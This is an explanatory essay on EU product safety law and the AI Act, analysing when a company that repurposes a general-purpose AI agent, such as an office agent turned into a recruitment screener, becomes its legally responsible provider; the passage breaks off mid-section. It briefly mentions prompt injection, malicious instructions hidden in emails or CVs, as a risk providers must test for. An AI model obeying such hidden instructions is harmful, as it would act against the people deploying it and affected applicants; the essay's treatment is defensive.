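# Who is responsible for the safety of a general-purpose AI agent after someone else repurposes it: EU product safety law and its limits

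## What is a repurposed agent, and what does EU product safety law ask of the people who supply it?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions through tools or other programs to reach a goal, with limited human supervision. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, while an agent can also look up the order, issue the refund and send the letter. Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many different products. An agent that runs on such a model tends to be general as well. A company that buys one for routine office work can switch it to sorting job applications or insurance claims with little more than a page of new instructions. The agent has then been repurposed, meaning that it does work its original developer did not have in mind.

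Under a long-standing European Union rule for physical goods, whoever substantially modifies a product takes on the duties of its manufacturer. The EU's AI Act of 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, extends this rule to AI systems. How well it fits an agent depends partly on what can be modified in an agent.

### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent as a model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, a set of tools, and the environment in which it runs. The post's example is an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The model reads each photo and works out the next step. The harness might require the agent to flag any item over a hundred dollars, or to submit nothing until the user confirms. The tools are the email, calendar and expense programs it can operate; without them it could read a receipt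 but not file it. The environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach, so the same agent has different data and stakes on a company laptop than on a private phone.

To work out who is responsible, it is more useful to divide the agent slightly differently, into model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, because different people control them. The model is a very large set of numbers produced by training. Changing it takes further training, and many business customers only use it over the internet, on someone else's servers. The instructions are ordinary text. Tools are connections that a customer can switch on. Permissions are settings, and in Anthropic's own apps users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Anyone who configures the agent can change the instructions, tools and permissions in an afternoon, and the effect can be drastic.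 For example, switching outgoing email from "needs approval" to "always allow" doesn't change the model, but it lets the agent turn down a job applicant without a person checking.

Safeguards are awkward because they sit in several places. Anthropic trains some into the model, such as a tendency to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous, and some resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in an email or document that the agent reads). It also monitors traffic for attacks. But confirmation steps and spending limits usually sit in the software around the model, where a later party can remove them. The trained safeguards survive this kind of repurposing but may not help much, because reading a CV and writing a courteous rejection are things a developer wants its model to do well, and neither looks like abuse.

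Anthropic concludes that an agent's behaviour depends on all the layers together, and that a well-trained model can still go wrong if it is carelessly configured. This view suits a company that sells models, because it shifts some of the responsibility to customers, but the market does look much as Anthropic describes it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Thirteen were business platforms, typically workflow builders on which customers assemble their own agents. To be included in the index, an agent had to work with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise. The typical repurposer can therefore freely change everything around the model but has hardly any influence on the model itself.

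### The people who handle it

The model developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model. An agent builder turns a model, or somebody else's general-purpose agent, into an agent for a particular job. An agent marketplace is an online service where third parties offer agents, or tools and skills for agents. A deployer is a person or body that uses the agent under its own authority for professional purposes, while a private user uses it only for personal purposes. An agent may also act on people who did not choose it, such as job applicants. One company often holds several of these roles, and the large model developers all sell agents that run on their own models.

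Each party in this chain lacks information that others have. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not their eventual uses. Adapters are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they fit the model to the setting where harm occurs. The final users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses from earlier in the chain. Some risks belong to no single supplier because they arise only when different suppliers' components are combined. Reed and colleagues infer that placing every duty on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, a large supplier in such chains, funded the work, but Staufer and colleagues also found gaps in information. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index,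 and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent as distinct from the model. A small firm that wanted to check an agent before adapting it would often have found no public safety information.

### What product safety law asks of a supplier

When knowledge about a product is scattered, EU product safety law makes a named party responsible for the whole product and requires that party to find out what it needs to know before selling it. The standard account is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). ICAEW (2022), the professional body of chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that the guide is not legally binding, but it is key to interpreting the rules. The guide applies mainly to goods that carry the CE marking, such as machinery, toys, medical equipment and drones.

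The manufacturer of a circular saw, for example, must work out how the saw could injure someone and design the danger away or guard against it. The saw must then go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. For many goods the manufacturer does this itself, but for riskier ones it must bring in an independent body. The manufacturer must also draw up technical documentation, declare in writing that the saw conforms and affix the CE marking before it may place the saw on the market. Its duties continue after the sale. If the blade guard cracks, for instance, the manufacturer must correct the fault and, if necessary, recall the saws.

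Software already complicates this framework a little. The law firm Cooley (2022) reads the 2022 guide as requiring the manufacturer of the final product to foresee the risks of any software in it, including safety-related cyber risks, as part of the first risk assessment. Online trade complicates the framework too, since a buyer can order goods directly from a seller outside the EU. According to the law firm White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*, the guide reflects the need for an accountable business within the EU, and a consumer who imports a product cannot hold the compliance duties. If there is no manufacturer, importer or authorised representative in the EU, the duties of that accountable business can fall to the company that stores and ships the goods. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission also plans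 to revise the framework, and has grouped three revisions, of the common template for product laws, of market surveillance and of standard-setting, under the name "European product act".

The AI Act keeps most of this structure but renames some parts. Its roles and its terms for supplying a product follow existing product law, according to RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider", meaning anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether for money or free. The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use directly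 to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use. Own use matters for repurposing because a company that builds a screening agent for its own personnel department can be a provider without selling the agent to anyone.

Post-market monitoring requires a provider to collect and review experience from actual use after it supplies a system, so that it can correct faults quickly. A withdrawal stops a system from moving further down the supply chain, while a recall retrieves it from deployers or disables it. Disabling software that runs on the developer's own servers is much easier than retrieving physical products. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, injury and damage to property, but also breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so an agent that discriminates against applicants can cause a serious incident without hurting anyone physically.

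Some doubt that the product safety approach works for AI. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) trace the AI Act's conformity assessments to product safety legislation and argue that the scheme tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risk and distinct roles. A saw meets these conditions, but an agent that its users keep connecting to new software may meet none of them.

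### Two tracks, and no category for agents

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the AI Act regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. A system is roughly the finished product, and a model is the engine inside it.

An AI system's obligations under the Act depend almost entirely on its use. The Act prohibits a few practices and attaches transparency duties to others, such as informing people that they are dealing with an AI. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product covered by EU product law, such as a medical device, or be such a product itself, where that law requires an outside assessment. Or its intended purpose can fall within Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that includes education, the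 administration of justice and employment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails under point 4(a) of that list. The provider of such an agent must manage risks, control the quality of data, document and log the system's operation, make human oversight possible and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also carry out the conformity assessment itself, since within Annex III only biometric systems currently involve outside bodies. This means that no one assesses the agent if no one in the supply chain realises that they are the provider.

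A model provider's duties depend much less on how the model is used. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, including informing the companies that build on it. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks that arise from the most capable models, must also assess and reduce those risks. A model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it.

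The AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, and the term has no legal definition, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act service desk. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system because it has some form of interface, so the rules of both tracks apply. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is preliminary. An amendment has since added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes that describe what assessment bodies are competent to assess, and the term places no duties on anyone who supplies an agent.

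Nannini and colleagues defend the omission as deliberate. They argue that a technology-neutral definition does not need rewriting whenever the architecture changes, and that an agent satisfies every element of it. They seem to be right, and Gardhouse and colleagues also accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act. The disagreement is about whether the Act assigns duties to people who can perform them. When an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately. Each has a different provider, and a third company may be the deployer.

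### When the rules apply

The dates have moved. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, chiefly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The official text bears the date 8 July 2026, though some secondary accounts give another; according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026), it entered into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has these milestones for agents:

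| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026 the Commission can already enforce the rules on the model inside a screening agent, but the high-risk rules on the agent itself will not apply for another year. Until then, data protection law provides some of the same protections through its limits on automated decisions about people. The standards are still late, with only one, on quality management, published by October 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists the rest as under development.

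There is also a grace period. If a provider has lawfully supplied at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A machine can keep the same design for years, but an agent whose provider swaps in a new model every few months could lose this exemption quickly, although it is not clear which updates would count as significant.

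### An office agent that screens job applicants

Suppose it is 2028 and the Annex III rules apply. A developer trains a general-purpose model and sells an office agent that runs on it. The agent's sales material mentions email, calendars and documents.

A small firm sees a market in recruitment and adapts an AI agent for it without changing the model. It writes instructions for scoring applicants against a job description, connects the agent to the software where employers keep applications, and removes the step where a person confirms each outgoing message. It then offers the agent under its own name as a recruitment assistant. A marketplace lists the assistant, and an employer finds it there, links it to a vacancy and keeps the default settings.

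One applicant meets every stated requirement, but the agent scores her below the cut-off and sends her a rejection, and nobody at the employer opens her CV. The model may have misread an unusual page layout, the firm's instructions may have penalised a gap in employment, or the employer may have described the job badly. The rejection may have required two of these together, and none of the companies involved could establish that from its own records alone.

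*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on a safety benchmark for agents, describes a simpler version of the case, in which an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter applications and there is no intermediary firm. According to the paper, someone must still be the provider of a high-risk AI system. In the version with the small firm, more parties could be the provider. The developer starts out as the provider of the office agent, and whether that role has passed to the small firm depends on what the law counts as a substantial modification or a change of intended purpose.

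## How does EU product law decide that a changed product has a new manufacturer?

The rule that moves a manufacturer's duties to someone else is older than the AI Act. Decision No 768/2008/EC, a template the EU adopted in 2008 for its product laws, treats importers and distributors as manufacturers if they sell a product under their own name or modify it in a way that may affect its compliance. The template does not define how large a change must be or mention a workshop or software company that is neither an importer nor a distributor. Later laws and guidance filled these gaps slightly differently for different products.

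### The three criteria in the Blue Guide

The most general answer is in the 2022 edition of the European Commission's *Blue Guide*. A product that someone has changed or overhauled after it entered service counts as a new product if all of the following are true:

1. The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
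3. Someone makes the changed product available, meaning that they supply it in the course of business. Where the law in question also covers putting into service, first use is enough.

Whoever makes the change must check these criteria case by case. If all three hold, that person becomes the manufacturer, with the same duties as the maker of any new product, and must put their own name and address on it. They can reuse old test results for anything they can show the change did not affect, but they sign the declaration of conformity for the whole product. Anyone who sells a modified product under their own name should treat it as new whether or not the criteria hold.

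Because the test refers to the initial risk assessment, the original manufacturer has some control over the outcome. If a maker sells a power drill with a range of attachments and has assessed them all, a shop that fits one of them has not made a new drill. Repairs don't make a new product either, even when the spare part performs better because technology has improved. EU product law mostly doesn't apply to end users, although national law may restrict what they do. The main exception is laws that also cover own use, such as machinery law, so a factory that rebuilds its own press can become a manufacturer without selling anything.

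### A bicycle and a baby monitor

Suppose a shop buys used bicycles, fits each with an electric motor and a battery, and sells them. The motor changes the bicycle's performance and arguably its type. If the original maker assessed the frame and brakes only for speeds people reach by pedalling, it did not foresee this change in its risk assessment. The battery adds a fire hazard, and the brakes now have to stop a heavier bicycle that spends more time at high speed. Because the shop sells the converted bicycles, all three criteria hold and the shop is the manufacturer. The conversion also changes which law applies. An ordinary bicycle is a general consumer product, while one with an electric motor to assist the rider usually counts as machinery and needs a CE marking.

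The answer is less clear if a rider brings in her own bicycle and pays the shop to fit the same motor. The work and the hazards are the same, but the shop has supplied only a motor and labour, because the rider already owned the bicycle. However, machinery law also covers putting a machine into service, so the shop may still have to treat the finished bicycle as a new machine.

The Blue Guide applies the same test to software. An update counts as maintenance if it does not change the product in a way that may affect compliance. It is a substantial modification if three conditions are all met: the update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the risk assessment did not foresee; it changes the hazard or raises the risk; and someone then supplies the updated product.

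For example, a company might buy video baby monitors, install its own software on them and resell them as devices that warn parents when a baby's breathing becomes irregular. The monitors were made to show parents a picture. They now also alert parents when to look, and the original maker had no reason to assess how often such an alarm would miss a problem. The risk has increased because parents who trust the alarm may check on the baby less often. Because the company sells the changed monitors, it becomes their manufacturer, even though the hardware is the same. If it had only closed a security hole in the video software, that would have been maintenance. If the original maker had added the breathing alarm through an update, it would have remained the manufacturer but would have had to assess the monitor again.

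### The versions written into law

The Blue Guide is not binding, but several laws now contain a version of its test. The broadest version is in the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which covers consumer products where no more specific EU safety law does. Under Article 13, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects the product's safety, was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or raises the risk. Unlike the Blue Guide, Article 13 does not require a change of performance, purpose or type. It exempts changes that consumers make, or have others make, for their own use, so a repair shop that alters a consumer's kettle at her request does not become its manufacturer.

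Article 13 also limits the new manufacturer's duties, though the drafting is odd. The duties cover the part that the modification affects, or the entire product if the modification has an impact on its safety. But a modification is substantial only if it has an impact on the product's safety, so read literally, every substantial modification would bring duties for the entire product and the limit would never apply. The drafters presumably meant to separate changes whose effects stay within one part from changes that affect the whole product.

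The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the machinery directive from January 2027 and sets a narrower test. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A software change can qualify, but only if it makes one of these measures necessary. Non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use do not become manufacturers.

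The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products with digital elements, and Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that can apply to an agent alongside the AI Act. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and the remaining provisions apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or changes the purpose for which the product was assessed. The CRA's recitals (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), which explain the law's aims, apply this test to software updates in much the same terms as the Blue Guide. They treat a security update as maintenance if it lowers the risk and does not change the intended purpose, but a new feature may be a substantial modification because it gives attackers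 more to target.

The Commission's draft guidance on the CRA, from March 2026, made this more concrete. According to the law firm Linklaters, whether a software update counts as a substantial change depends on whether it introduces new threat vectors (routes of attack) or materially alters existing attack scenarios. A breathing alarm that sends video to a remote server probably would. Whoever makes or commissions a substantial change becomes the manufacturer. The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and it too is not binding.

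Medical device law gives the most weight to purpose. Under Article 16 of Regulation (EU) 2017/745, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations, and so does anyone who modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. A change of purpose is enough, whether or not it increases the risk. The reseller of baby monitors might well come under this law, because software alone can be a medical device and monitoring a baby's breathing may be a medical purpose.

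The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities' representatives, also provides a flowchart for software changes in its guidance MDCG 2020-3. The flowchart is used to decide whether a device approved under the older directives has changed so significantly that it loses its transitional treatment, not to decide who the manufacturer is. It sorts software changes by what they do, regardless of how many lines of code they alter. Bug fixes and security updates generally do not count as significant. A new diagnostic feature does, and so does replacing a user's input with an algorithm that acts without it. The small recruitment firm made a similar change to the office agent when it removed the step where a person confirms each message.

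| Rules | Trigger | New duty-holder | Extent of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide (not binding) | Unforeseen change of performance, purpose or type, with a changed hazard or higher risk, followed by supply | Whoever makes the change | Whole product, but old tests remain usable for unaffected aspects |
| GPSR | Unforeseen change that affects safety, with a new or changed hazard or higher risk | Whoever makes the change, except for consumers' own use | Affected part, or whole product if its safety is affected |
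| Machinery Regulation | Unforeseen change that creates a hazard or raises risk and requires certain protective measures | Whoever makes the change, except non-professionals for their own use | The affected machine, which may be only part of a production line |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Change that affects cybersecurity compliance or the intended purpose | Whoever makes the change and supplies the product | Affected part, or whole product if its overall cybersecurity is affected; importers and distributors take on the full duties |
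| Medical Devices Regulation | New intended purpose, or a change that may affect compliance | Whoever makes the change | All of the manufacturer's obligations |

A company that puts an unaltered product to a new use may therefore become the manufacturer under the medical device rules but not under the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification, like the CRA's, includes a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed.

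Businesses and legislators have complained about the lack of a common definition. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025), a 2022 evaluation of the framework found uncertainty about refurbished and substantially modified products. The European Parliament has called for a harmonised definition and a standard assessment procedure, partly so that authorities do not mistake repairers and refurbishers for manufacturers. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) reports that the Environmental Coalition on Standards wants used goods with a CE marking to keep their presumption of conformity, with only the refurbishment assessed.

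The Blue Guide is a weak substitute for such a definition. *EU's new Blue Guide*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr, objects that the Commission sometimes uses the guide to stretch legal definitions beyond their wording. The objection has some force here, because the 2008 template mentions only importers and distributors, while the guide extends the test to anyone who makes an important change. The newer laws have largely fixed this by explicitly covering those who modify products.

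### Does the GPSR cover stand-alone software?

The CRA expressly covers software products, but it deals with cybersecurity. The GPSR is a useful fallback for other dangers only if it applies to software that people obtain without a physical product, which is how they obtain most agents. The GPSR defines a product as "any item" that is intended for consumers or that they are likely to use, whether or not it is connected to other items, but it does not define "item".

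On a wide reading, stand-alone software is an item. The definition does not require a physical form, and it covers things that people receive free of charge or as part of a service, which is how they get much of their software. The aspects that count towards a product's safety include its cybersecurity features and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". Article 6 also refers to "non-embedded items" that determine, change or complete the way another product works, and an app that controls a heater seems to be such an item. If the app is an item in Article 6, it is probably also one in the definition. Recital 166 of the AI Act gives this reading some support by describing the GPSR as a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk.

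On a narrow reading, software matters only when it is part of a physical product or affects one. Article 6 treats the app as a factor in assessing the heater, which suggests that the heater is the product. The traceability rules mention software "embedded into the product" alongside parts and components. Other rules also seem to be written for physical goods, since distributors must look after storage and transport conditions, online offers must include a picture, and a recall aims to get the product back. Recital 166 concerns AI systems "related to products", which could just mean AI inside physical goods. The EU expressly listed software as a product when it revised its compensation rules for defective products in 2024, but it had not done so in the GPSR a year earlier.

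The wide reading fits the definition better. Rules about storage can have no application to an app, and the GPSR already allows a manufacturer to put identifying details in an accompanying document if the nature of the product rules out a label. But the wording does not settle the matter, and the question affects fewer agents than it may seem, because the GPSR protects the health and safety of consumers. A recruitment agent that only employers use is not a consumer product, and an unfair rejection is not ordinarily a safety matter. The GPSR is much more likely to cover a household agent that orders medicines or operates an oven. The choice of reading also matters to an online marketplace that lists such an agent, because the marketplace's duties under the GPSR depend on whether the agent is a product.

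### What the test takes for granted

The test works well for the bicycle shop because somebody assessed the bicycle before the shop altered it, fitting the motor is a definite event, and the shop can check the result, but none of these conditions is guaranteed for software.

Whether a manufacturer foresaw a change depends on what it assessed at the start. Article 9 of the GPSR requires every manufacturer of consumer products to carry out an internal risk analysis before the first sale, so there should always be one to consult. General-purpose AI systems generally lack such a reference point, according to Schnurr (2026) in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. These systems have not been through a conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so a test that compares a changed product with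 an assessed one cannot apply to them in the same way. Where an initial assessment does exist, Schnurr points out that its scope is a strategic choice. The fewer uses and configurations a provider assesses, the more re-assessment it leaves to its customers. A bicycle maker has the same choice, but people change bicycles in a more limited number of ways.

The test also applies only if someone has made the change. Schnurr describes a hospital that links several AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates the risk of an operation for a patient, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, under a plan it had declared in advance, and the estimates improve for elderly patients. The alarm system may now work less well, because its vendor validated it against the old estimates. The hospital's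 set-up has become riskier, although the planned update is probably not a substantial modification and nobody has changed the alarm system.

Existing product law partly addresses this. The GPSR requires manufacturers to consider how their product will interact with others if the combination is reasonably foreseeable, and under the Blue Guide a person who combines several products can be responsible for the combination as one finished product. The hospital or its IT contractor might be that person. But these duties apply when somebody designs or assembles the products, and in Schnurr's example the problem arises later. As Ashton explains, the Commission's evaluation identified a related weakness in the framework, which concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market, even though repair and recycling may require further assessments afterwards.

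A series of small changes causes a similar difficulty. The Blue Guide compares a changed product with its original performance, purpose or type, so one company's minor changes can add up to a substantial modification. But if five companies each make one minor change, the product may end up just as far from the original even though none of them has made a substantial modification.

Finally, the new manufacturer has to be able to assess what it has made. The GPSR requires the original manufacturer to keep its technical documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but Article 9 doesn't give a company that wants to modify the product a right to see it. The original manufacturer only has to tell other businesses in the supply chain about safety issues it has identified. Without the documentation, a modifier may have to repeat the original manufacturer's tests. This is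 tolerable for the bicycle shop, which can load the frame until it bends and measure the braking distance. The baby monitor company can play recordings of sleeping babies to its software and count the missed alarms, though it will know less about cases it didn't think to record. A company that adapts an agent through another company's online service can also test what the agent does, but it can't examine the model, and the developer may replace the model after the tests.

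## When does a company that repurposes an agent become its provider?

The AI Act's version of the new-manufacturer rule is Article 25(1). It applies to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, so it avoids the gap in the 2008 template, which mentioned only importers and distributors. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by a law firm, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it does any of the following:

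- (a) it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- (b) it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- (c) it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The 2026 amendments, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, rewrote other parts of Article 25 but not this list. None of the three rules requires a sale, so they also cover an employer that alters an agent for its own use.

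### Putting a new name on the agent

Rule (a) covers rebranding. If a staffing agency buys a CV-screening agent that has passed its conformity assessment and sells it under the agency's name, the agency is the provider, even if it changes nothing else. The two companies can agree to divide the obligations differently, for example by leaving the technical documentation with the original vendor. It is unclear from the wording whether such a contract binds the authorities or only the companies. Rules (b) and (c) contain no similar allowance for contracts.

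Article 25's rule on renaming covers only systems that are already high-risk, so a company that renames a general office agent and keeps selling it for email and calendars does not become its provider. Under the Blue Guide's broader approach to physical goods, a company that sells any product under its own name generally takes on the manufacturer's duties.

### Modifying an agent that is already high-risk

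Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Unlike the Blue Guide's test, this definition does not depend on whether the risk has increased. A change that makes a system more accurate could therefore qualify, since accuracy is one of the requirements. However, it would be odd to say that an improvement "affects" compliance if the system easily met the accuracy requirement before and still does.

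The explanatory text is a little stricter than the definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals do not override the articles they explain, but a cautious company would probably follow the stricter wording.

A substantially modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Suppose a screening agent adjusts its scores according to which candidates an employer goes on to interview. If the provider has limited how far the scores can move and has tested the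 agent at those limits, the agent can keep adjusting within them without a new assessment. Schnurr points out that changes beyond the limits set in the risk assessment could create new risks, and the exception would not cover them.

Schnurr also proposes sorting changes by the layer they affect: the model, the surrounding system with its tools and prompts, the safeguards, or the organisation, including who oversees the system. This suits agents because most people who adapt one never change the model. For example, an employer might buy a screening agent that its provider assessed with a person approving every rejection, then turn the approvals off. That changes only one setting, but high-risk systems must have human oversight. Unless the provider also assessed the agent with approvals off, the employer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

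### Giving an agent a new purpose

Rule (c) matters most for general-purpose agents, because the other two apply only to systems that are already high-risk and a general-purpose agent usually is not. It doesn't require any technical change, because the Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A company can give an agent a new purpose by writing new ones.

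In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a recruiting tool. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs, inserts them into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The chat system itself is unchanged, but the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it uses the chat system for recruitment.

The more sensible reading of the Act is that a newcomer's own statements can change an agent's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose as the use intended *by the provider*. Read literally, this might mean that nobody else can change it, but then rule (c), which is addressed to third parties, would never apply. For a firm that sells a recruitment agent, the relevant statements are those on its website and in its instructions for use. For an employer that builds one in-house, they are presumably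 those in the internal documents and the prompt. It is harder to say when the purpose has changed if nobody writes anything down and staff gradually start using an office assistant to compare candidates.

The agent must also contribute enough to the sensitive task. Schnurr describes a spectrum, at one end of which an AI component has no material effect on the outcome of the wider process. An agent that only converts CVs to a common layout before a person reads them might be at that end, while an agent that ranks the candidates is near the other. Article 6(3) lets a provider classify a system in an Annex III area as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification suggest that this exception may be narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission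 publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft's approach extends to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If the final version keeps this, a company could hardly avoid the rules by splitting recruitment into small steps and giving each to a different agent.

### Who is the provider of the recruitment assistant?

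In the running example, a small firm turns a developer's office agent into a recruitment assistant. Rules (a) and (b) do not apply because the office agent, sold for email, calendars and documents, was not high-risk. The firm becomes the assistant's provider under rule (c) because it advertises the assistant for scoring job applicants, a use listed in Annex III.

The firm also connected the agent to applicant-tracking software and removed the step where a person confirms each message. It would be the provider even if it had only written a page of instructions and a new product description. Removing the confirmation step still matters because the firm now has to show that its assistant allows adequate human oversight.

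The employer keeps the default settings and uses the assistant for the purpose the firm advertises, so it remains a deployer. If it later reconfigured the assistant to choose which employees to dismiss, it could in turn become the provider, under rule (b) because the assistant was already high-risk.

If the small firm had started from a bare model instead of a finished office agent, it would probably be a provider under the Act's ordinary definition, without Article 25, because it would have developed an AI system and supplied it under its own name. Its duties would be the same, but it could demand different help from the developer, because the duty to cooperate with a new provider falls on whoever first supplied the *system*.

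### What the new provider takes on

The new provider has the same obligations as any other provider of a high-risk system. For the recruitment assistant, they look roughly like this:

| Duty | What the small firm would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how the assistant could wrongly reject or disadvantage applicants, and reduce those risks |
| Data governance | Check that the data it uses to develop and test the assistant are suitable, and look for bias |
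| Documentation and logging | Describe how the assistant works and make it record its operation automatically |
| Information for deployers | Tell employers what the assistant is for, how to use it and where it is unreliable |
| Human oversight | Design the assistant so that a person can understand, override and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Test it on difficult material, such as unusual page layouts or CVs that contain hidden instructions |
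| Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing and later changes |
| Conformity assessment | Check the assistant against the requirements, sign the EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking |
| Registration | Enter the assistant in the EU database of high-risk systems |
| Duties after supply | Monitor the assistant in use, correct faults, report serious incidents and cooperate with authorities |

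This is a lot to require of a company that may have contributed only a page of text. The 2026 amendments help slightly by letting small and medium-sized companies submit their technical documentation on a simplified form. These companies can also put effort into quality management in proportion to their size, as long as they still reach the same level of protection.

The data governance rules are hard to apply to a company that trains nothing. Under the amended Article 10, if developing a system does not involve training models, the rules cover only the data used for testing. The small firm could argue that this applies to its work, but an authority could reply that the assistant contains a trained model, whoever trained it. Even if the firm is right, it needs a realistic set of test applications. It may also need to know whether the assistant gives lower scores to, say, applicants from an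 ethnic minority. The new Article 4a allows it to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The firm must protect the data well and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

When the small firm becomes the provider, the developer stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" under Article 25(2). The developer is still the provider of the office agent it sells to everyone else, and of the model inside both products. It must normally give the new provider information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its agent is not to be turned into a high-risk system.

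The supervisor probably changes too. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, has exclusive responsibility for most systems that come from the same company as their model, including the developer's office agent. The recruitment assistant has a different provider from its model, so a national market surveillance authority would ordinarily supervise it. Repurposing can therefore move an agent from an authority that also supervises the underlying model to one that may never have dealt with the original developer.

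### Four changes to a recruitment system

It is harder to say whether the duty moves when a company makes a smaller change to a system that is already high-risk. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking external candidates against a defined competency profile for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature for judging candidates from video recordings. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in its assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the new provider.

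Schnurr goes on to describe four milder variants and leaves them open, but the wording of the Act suggests an answer to each.

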